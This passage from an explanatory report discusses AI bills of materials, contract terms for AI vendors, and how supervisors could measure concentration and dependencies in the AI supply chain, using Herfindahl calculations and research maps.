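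| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A customer who checked only whether the field was present would have been misled.

The zeros are probably due more to the generator than to the models, since it is hard to believe that none of nearly 98,000 popular models had documentation on its intended use. Some of the other missing fields, such as "autonomyType", belong to SPDX's AI profile, but the generator writes CycloneDX. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may affect which fields appear. They also measured only whether information was present, so a list with false entries could score as well as an accurate one.

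Component lists can be inaccurate even for ordinary software. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reports that most studies of generated software bills of materials (SBOMs) have found errors. One study found that the SBOMs consistently listed fewer components than the software contained, and others found that different tools produced different lists for the same project. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that a component is absent.

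A generator can do better with access to a developer's own training records. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that extracts structured facts from those records and has a language model write the descriptive parts. In preliminary tests on eight projects, the tool was highly accurate on the structured fields but less reliable on the text. Such a tool could help the laboratory or the vendor list the parts it made itself, but it can't recover facts that another company withheld.

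### What critics say about the G7 list

Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, liked much of the G7 document. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, he objects that organizations would struggle to measure many of the clusters consistently, or even to agree on what they mean. He and Leiserson, a colleague at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, develop the criticism in *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). They point to "security controls" as an open-ended element. One vendor might answer "encryption" and another might send 40 pages, and no program could usefully compare the two.

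They also argue that "minimum elements" don't set a minimum if nobody has to include them. Software companies, security researchers and others developed the original SBOM elements through an open process, which the G7 document lacked. The objection has some force, because the vendor in the example could fill in the G7 elements carefully and still leave the insurer unable to compare its tool with a rival's.

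The G7 group itself warns that a list is "not sufficient" to improve security. Customers also need tools that scan for vulnerabilities and notices that announce them. Nathanson and colleagues add that a list of parts doesn't show how they combine to create a weakness. Friedman and Leiserson concede that a list can't show what a system does at a given moment, especially if it uses outside tools or looks up new information. A complete list of the claims tool's parts wouldn't show how often it misreads a repair bill.

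### Creating supply and demand

Friedman and Leiserson propose two ways to get better lists into use. The supply-side proposal is for developers, customers, researchers and governments to agree on a smaller set of fields. Their starting set has 21 fields, 12 for datasets and 9 for models, including a separate field for lineage. It omits the number of parameters and the training methods, which seems sensible if the purpose is to trace failures.

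The vendor could fill in seven of the nine model fields for GPT-5. The two missing ones would be lineage and the integrity reference (usually a hash), which are the most useful for tracing an inherited flaw or detecting a change. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, but they want the list to include these fields and mark the gaps, in the hope that customers will push for answers.

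Governments and large customers would begin by requiring suppliers to know what is in their products. A supplier would keep an inventory and mark what it doesn't know. If a customer asked whether a certain component was present, the supplier would have to answer, but it wouldn't have to hand over the inventory. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of third-party software in their custom programs.

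A US rule on internet-connected cars changed in a similar way. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the Commerce Department first proposed that companies submit a software or hardware bill of materials every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the final rule let them keep their records and provide them on request. This protects secrets, but a customer may learn that a supplier's inventory is poor only after something has gone wrong. Friedman and Leiserson suggest reducing that risk through contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification.

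They recommend defining the fields and requiring the lists at the same time. Without demand, defining the fields could become a long academic exercise. If governments required full lists before anyone agreed on the contents, each customer might ask for something different. Their sample legislation would take about two years, with 540 days to settle the fields and another 180 to put the requirement into government contracting rules. The US government has moved the other way on ordinary software. In January 2026 it withdrew a rule that had required suppliers to attest to their security practices, and left agencies to judge the risks themselves, according to Morgan Lewis.

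These proposals address the complaint about vague fields better than the complaint that a list doesn't secure anything. Friedman co-wrote the paper, so it extends his criticism and isn't an independent reply to it.

### Contract terms

The insurer doesn't have to wait for an agreed standard. The law firm Foley advises manufacturers to write the contents of an AI bill of materials into their contracts with suppliers, and most of its advice would suit an insurer. The contract with the vendor could require:

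- a list at signing that names the main model, the fallback, their versions and the services that run them;
- a new list whenever the vendor or its suppliers retrain a model, change important data or replace a component;
- notice of such changes before they reach the insurer's claims;
- a promise that the list is accurate, with a right to an audit if an error contributes to a failure;
- similar duties for the vendor's own suppliers.

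The last term is the hardest to get. A small vendor may be unable to make a large laboratory accept it, and will break its own contract if it promises information it can't obtain. When a supplier won't disclose something directly, Foley suggests alternatives such as a review by an outside expert or disclosure under stricter confidentiality. The insurer could at least require the vendor to pass on every notice it receives and to mark whatever the laboratory won't reveal.

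How often the vendor should update the list depends on the component. CISA recommends a new SBOM for every version of a program, but warns that online services change so often that issuing one for each change could overwhelm both vendors and customers. The vendor could keep the current list online, store a dated copy of each earlier one, and notify the insurer only of changes to the models, their instructions or the rule for switching to the fallback. If a batch of claims from March later turned out to be wrong, the insurer could look up what the tool contained that month.

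A list that names GPT-5 will need updating when OpenAI retires the model on December 11, 2026. Under these terms, the vendor would have to name the replacement model before using it, and the insurer could first run its settled claims through that model.

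## How could the whole AI supply chain be measured?

The insurer's list covers a single tool. An insurance supervisor, the public body that oversees insurers, wants to know how many insurers' tools would stop if one laboratory's model failed. To find out, it would have to combine many such lists into a map of who depends on whom.

### The supply chain as a graph

A map of the whole AI supply chain adds services and applications as nodes to the graph of models and datasets in *AI Supply Chains*. Each arrow, or edge, represents a dependency.

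Take ten applications. Five buy from vendor V1, three buy from vendor V2, and two buy directly from laboratory L2. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. Among the direct suppliers it is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

The index is 1 if one supplier has every customer, and 1/*n* if *n* suppliers have equal shares. Its reciprocal is therefore the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, here about 2.6.

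Now suppose V1 and V2 both call a model from laboratory L1. L1 then stands behind eight of the ten applications, and the index among laboratories is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

or the equivalent of 1.5 equal suppliers. The customers' own contracts would suggest a healthier market than the one they are in.

If V2 won't name its model, nobody outside can calculate the second figure. It is 0.68 if V2 uses L1, 0.50 if it uses L2, and 0.38 if it uses some third laboratory. (It could even be 0.32, if V2 used a different new laboratory for each of its three customers.) One vendor's silence turns a number into a range, and the same happens to most of the other useful measures:

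| Measure | Definition | If V2 names L1 | If V2 names nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Applications that stop if L1 fails | 8 | 5 to 8 |
| Depth | Steps in the longest chain behind an application | 2 | At least 2 |
| Concentration | Herfindahl index among laboratories | 0.68 | 0.38 to 0.68 |
| Time to replace | Application-days lost if L1 closes and each application needs ten days to switch | 80 | 50 to 80 |
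| Unknown edges | Links that must exist but have an unnamed supplier | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

The unweighted share of unknown edges can mislead. One unknown edge in twelve is only 8%, but it leaves three applications in ten with an unknown laboratory. Concentration also has to be measured separately at each layer. If L1 and L2 rent machines from the same cloud company, the concentration index is 1 among cloud companies, whatever it is among laboratories.

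### Four ways to find the links

Researchers have tried to map parts of the AI supply chain in several ways. For *Ecosystem Graphs*, Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2023) compiled a map by hand from research papers, news and press releases. By March 2023 they had recorded 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications, with 356 dependencies between them. They chose assets that seemed prominent, influential or typical of a wider class, so the map was not a representative sample. It is now mainly of historical interest.

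Their treatment of gaps is still useful. They wrote "none" when they looked for a fact and did not find it, and "unknown" when the fact must exist but nobody had published it. Every model was trained on some hardware, for example, so a missing hardware entry is "unknown". Without that distinction, nobody can count unknown edges. They used "dark matter" for assets that must exist but that the public knows almost nothing about, such as the dataset behind GPT-4.

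Software can measure far more of the supply chain if the records are already in a standard form. The census in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and links them using the labels in which uploaders name a parent model. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) starts from applications instead. It traces the models, datasets and software libraries behind 3,859 applications hosted on Hugging Face, and calls the result LLMSCBench.

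*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest map, whose nodes are organizations. The team wrote a program that searches Google, month by month since November 2022, for deals and partnerships involving 36 model providers. A language model reads the pages and lists each relationship described. The team extracted relationships between about 9,700 organizations from more than 13,000 documents. Stricter filtering left 4,520 organizations and 37,472 relationships.

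| Map | Source of the links | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Researchers reading public documents | Small, hand-picked and out of date |
| *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* | Labels written by uploaders | Unlabeled descendants, closed models, actual use |
| Ma and colleagues | Application pages, model pages and software files | Applications hosted elsewhere, services called privately |
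| Cen and colleagues | News, press releases and company blogs | Private deals, small firms, sources not in English |

All four maps would probably miss the insurer's claims tool, because its vendor has a private contract with the laboratory and neither company has any reason to announce it. Cen said in a May 2025 talk about the project that confidentiality clauses hide many of the ties the team was looking for. Private use of closed models is therefore the largest gap in the maps, and searching more public documents would do little to fill it.

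LLMSCBench gives some idea of how such a gap affects the figures. It lists models for only 2,008 of its applications (52%). Some of the rest may call a closed model through its provider's service, and others may have an empty field. If 48% of a market is unknown, a laboratory with a known share of 10% could have anything from 10% to 58%. That laboratory alone would contribute between 0.01 and 0.34 to the Herfindahl index, a range too wide to be useful to a supervisor.

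### Depth and reach on Hugging Face

Ma and colleagues found that most chains of fine-tuned models had a depth of two or less, although one, descended from a Cohere model, reached 40. IBM's Granite 3.1 had a more typical large family, with 146 descendants over five generations at the time of the census snapshot.

Documentation gets worse as the chain gets longer. In the census, a parent model's card is about twice as long as its child's, and the cards of about 30% of derivative models contain a phrase showing that software wrote them. Licenses also differed in 15% of some 320,000 parent-child pairs, and the changes tended to be from restrictive terms to permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma license requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the license, but most descendants with a different license use Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such clause. The new license doesn't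 cancel the original terms, so a vendor that reads only the license on its fallback model may be breaking conditions set two generations earlier.

Ma and colleagues traced 98,436 of the 109,211 models in their dataset (90.1%) back to 161 models. Their collection method overstates this concentration. They began with 2,975 models that applications use directly, then added every relative their crawler could find. If a model had thousands of descendants, they all entered the dataset, while unrelated models were left out unless an application used them.

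The number of descendants is also a poor measure of how many people a failure would affect, since many uploaded models have hardly any users. Of the models that applications use directly, 2,059 serve only one application each. The most popular, the image generator FLUX.1-dev, serves 64, or about 3% of the applications that name their models. (The dataset includes many models that aren't language models.) A flaw in one directly used model would seldom stop many applications, though a flaw inherited from a shared ancestor could affect more.

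Datasets have the weakest records. Only 308 applications named their training data. Ma and colleagues found 68 cases in which one dataset derived from another, even after searching the models' descriptions with a language model and checking the results by hand.

Software libraries are much easier to trace, because an application on Hugging Face usually comes with a file that tells the computer which libraries to install. Ma and colleagues followed these links automatically through 8,862 libraries and checked each one against databases of known flaws. They found that 49% of the applications depended on a library with a known vulnerability, and that about 70% of those could reduce the risk by updating. Libraries are probably easier to trace because developers have more incentive to list them correctly, since an application may fail to start if its library list is wrong but will still run if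 its dataset list is wrong. Records that software creates and uses are likely to stay more accurate than forms that people fill in once a year.

### Concentration and choke points

Cen and colleagues come closest to measuring the whole industry. They find that Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties. They also calculated a score that is higher for organizations that supply other suppliers. Among well-connected organizations, the chip manufacturer TSMC scores highest, and US government bodies, which mostly buy, score near the bottom.

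To check the data, the team compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with their sources. Forty-five were entirely correct, one had the wrong status (proposed instead of established), and the team could no longer check the other four, for instance because a page had disappeared. This is good evidence that most of the recorded relationships are real, but the check didn't measure how many the search missed.

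The concentration figures need more caution:

| Type of tie between companies | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and hardware | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Models | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Data | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| All | 0.020 | 51.0 |

Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when the index exceeds 0.18. By that standard, AI hardware would look like a competitive market with 18 equal companies, despite Nvidia's dominance of AI chips. The index counts reported relationships, not sales. An order for $14 billion of chips can count the same as a small pilot project, and a relationship counts again in each month that a document mentions it. Microsoft and OpenAI, whose dealings are constantly in the news, have a recorded tie in all 48 months. The calculation also appears to credit both ends of each tie, so buyers count alongside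 sellers. A company that sold to everybody would then hold only half of the total, and the index could not get much above 0.25. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that shares of revenue would probably show higher concentration.

They also argue that the figure for models, 27.6, suggests good coverage because it is below the 36 providers they started from. This isn't convincing, because a search that starts from 36 companies will find a network centered on them, however much it misses elsewhere.

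The trend is uncertain too. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has been rising, because the top tenth of companies hold a growing share of the ties and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, has gone up. But the reciprocal of the Herfindahl index, which gives the equivalent number of equal-sized companies, has also risen, which suggests that concentration has fallen. The two measures can move in opposite directions when many small companies enter a market. Suppose four laboratories each have a quarter of the customers, and then 100 newcomers take 4% between them. The Gini coefficient jumps from 0 to 0.92, but the equivalent number of equal-sized laboratories rises slightly, from 4 to 4.3. A customer who fears depending on a single laboratory is no worse off, so the Herfindahl index is the better measure of that risk.

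To find choke points, Cen and colleagues used software to group the organizations into clusters whose members deal mostly with one another, then counted each organization's ties to other clusters. In hardware, Nvidia has 165 and AMD has 48. TSMC has only 27, although it makes chips for both, and neither could quickly find another manufacturer for its most advanced designs. A company with few ties can therefore still be almost impossible to replace. None of the four maps measures how long replacement would take, which is what a deployer most needs to know in an emergency.

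The map shows how a dependency can pass through a better-known company. One entry records that ByteDance used OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft's cloud service. Another records that IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one. Such a client could honestly name IBM as its only supplier, even though its application also depends on OpenAI.

### What financial supervisors already collect

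Financial supervisors can demand information that researchers can't get. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for IT services. Firms submit the register to their national supervisor, and EU authorities combine the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole financial sector.

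The register already contains much of the information needed for the graph. It identifies suppliers by standard codes, so that one company doesn't appear under several names. For services that support a critical or important function, it also records how easily the firm could replace the supplier and the chain of subcontractors that the service relies on.

An EU insurer that classed claims sorting as an important function would therefore have to list the vendor and probably also the laboratory behind it. If it classed the tool as a minor convenience, it would have to list only the vendor. The original template has no category for language models, so the tool would probably appear as ordinary online software. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI laboratory.

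The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) expects major AI and cloud providers to be designated under it. The paper compares reliance on a few models to a monoculture, in which one disease can destroy every plant. It also reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified the concentration of model and infrastructure providers as a possible risk to the financial system.

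International work is at an earlier stage. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities but can't bind them. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of FSB members and sets out direct indicators of AI use and proxies. A direct indicator might be the number of insurers whose tools call a given laboratory's model, and a proxy might be how much insurers spend on that laboratory's services. The report also includes a case study of the AI supply chain, which the FSB organizes around how critical suppliers are, how concentrated they are and how easily firms could replace them. These three criteria correspond quite closely to reach, concentration and time to replace.

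According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB found that authorities were still at an "early stage" and that limited data and a lack of transparency made dependence on outside suppliers particularly difficult to monitor. Central Banking's *FSB urges tighter oversight of AI adoption in finance* adds that inconsistent definitions and reporting requirements cause some of the gaps. For the same ten applications, a supervisor who defined the supplier as whoever signs the contract would report an index of 0.38, while one who defined it as whoever made the model would report 0.68.

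Many firms also couldn't fill in a complete register if a supervisor asked. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Plexal and GCSCC, 2026) reports a survey of 18 people from 13 organizations, taken before a workshop on the subject. Fourteen of them (78%) said their organization had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The sample is small and self-selected, so the percentage shouldn't be applied to companies in general, but people who attend such a workshop probably know more about their suppliers than most.

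### Who could report what

Each company can report the links on either side of it. One way to divide the work would be:

| Who reports | What they report | How often | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Important applications, direct suppliers, tested time to switch | Yearly, and after a change of supplier | Their supervisor |
| Vendors | The models, laboratories and clouds behind each product | After each change | Customers; the supervisor on request |
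| Laboratories | The vendors and resellers they supply, and the clouds they use | Quarterly | A supervisor or AI regulator |
| Model-sharing websites | Declared parent models and download counts | Continuously | Everyone |
| Supervisors | Reach, concentration and unknown links at each layer | Yearly | Everyone, in rounded figures |

The vendors' row contains little beyond the list of parts the insurer already wants in its contract. The laboratories' row would add the most, because it lets a supervisor check a link from both ends. V2's customers report that they use V2, and L1 reports that it supplies V2. The supervisor can then be fairly confident that the index is 0.68, even if V2 never names its model to anyone.

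This would not always work. L1 may know that V2 is a customer without knowing whether V2 uses the model in its claims tool or only to help its own programmers. If V2 buys through a cloud company, as ByteDance did, L1 may see only the cloud company. An insurance supervisor may also have no authority over a laboratory in another country. The reports also have to use the same identifiers. Cen and colleagues had 15,406 different names in their raw data, partly because one company can appear under several names, and had to decide whether to count Google DeepMind as part of Google.

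In a small market, even summary figures can reveal confidential information. If the supervisor published an index of exactly 0.68, a competitor who knew the three suppliers' customer numbers could work out that V2 uses L1, because the index would be 0.50 if V2 used L2 and 0.38 if it used a third laboratory. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to round the figure heavily or combine several markets. Either would bring back some of the uncertainty for the public, though the supervisor would still have the exact number.

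A map of links is also less useful without a place to report faults. Bommasani and colleagues compare AI with the car industry, where US law has led to recalls of more than 390 million vehicles since 1966. The safety agency can trace a faulty batch of brakes to the cars that contain it, and investigators can trace a problem shared by several makes of car back to a common part. Bommasani and colleagues doubted that a warning about a poisoned dataset would reliably reach everyone who had built on it. The situation does not seem to have improved much. GCSCC has been interviewing the people behind AI bills of materials, and it lists the lack of a global repository of AI vulnerabilities among the main challenges. When Ma and colleagues searched online discussions for reports of problems with applications, models and datasets, only 8.9% of the posts they found described a real risk.

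### How far could anyone trust the figures?

A simple count treats every application as equally important. If the two insurers that buy directly from L2 handle 90% of all claims, weighting by claims gives L2 a share of 0.9 and L1 a share of 0.1, so the index is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The index has risen only from 0.68, but the choke point has moved from L1 to L2. Claims are an easy weight to agree on within insurance, but weighing an insurer's claims tool against a hospital's transcription software is much harder, so comparisons across industries would always depend partly on judgment.

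Companies may also report inaccurately. Public figures already conflict. Within a day in February 2026, news reports put Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI at up to $100 billion and at roughly $20 billion. In a confidential register, a supervisor should probably worry most about overly optimistic reports. A vendor may honestly believe that its fallback would take over within an hour, though nobody has tried it. A drill would reveal this kind of error, which checking both ends of a link would miss. The supervisor could ask the largest insurers to run for a day without their main model and report how long the switch took and how many claims went wrong.

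A public map could show attackers where to strike. The two attacks on LiteLLM reached many companies through one shared tool, and a ranking of tools by reach would give attackers a list of similar targets. However, attackers can already learn a lot from download counts, and Cen and colleagues' data is public. Which version a company runs and whether it has a working fallback are more sensitive. A supervisor doesn't have to publish those facts, but a confidential database of them for a whole industry would itself be a valuable target.

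The data would also go out of date quickly. If 10% of links changed each quarter, only about 66% of a register would still be correct after a year (0.9⁴). The true rate is unknown, but nearly half of the applications in LLMSCBench first appeared in 2025, the year the team collected them. In one week of March 2023, companies announced more than a dozen products that depended on GPT-4. Cen and colleagues record each relationship's status as of the document's date, so a partnership that ended without an announcement stays in the map.

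Some links probably last longer than others. A vendor may change model versions every few months but stay with the same laboratory and cloud for years. A yearly register could therefore track laboratories and clouds reasonably well, while the vendor keeps its own list of versions. The register should also record when each contract ends. For example, Reddit's agreement to license its content to OpenAI expires in 2027, and a supervisor with that date would know when to ask whether the link still exists.
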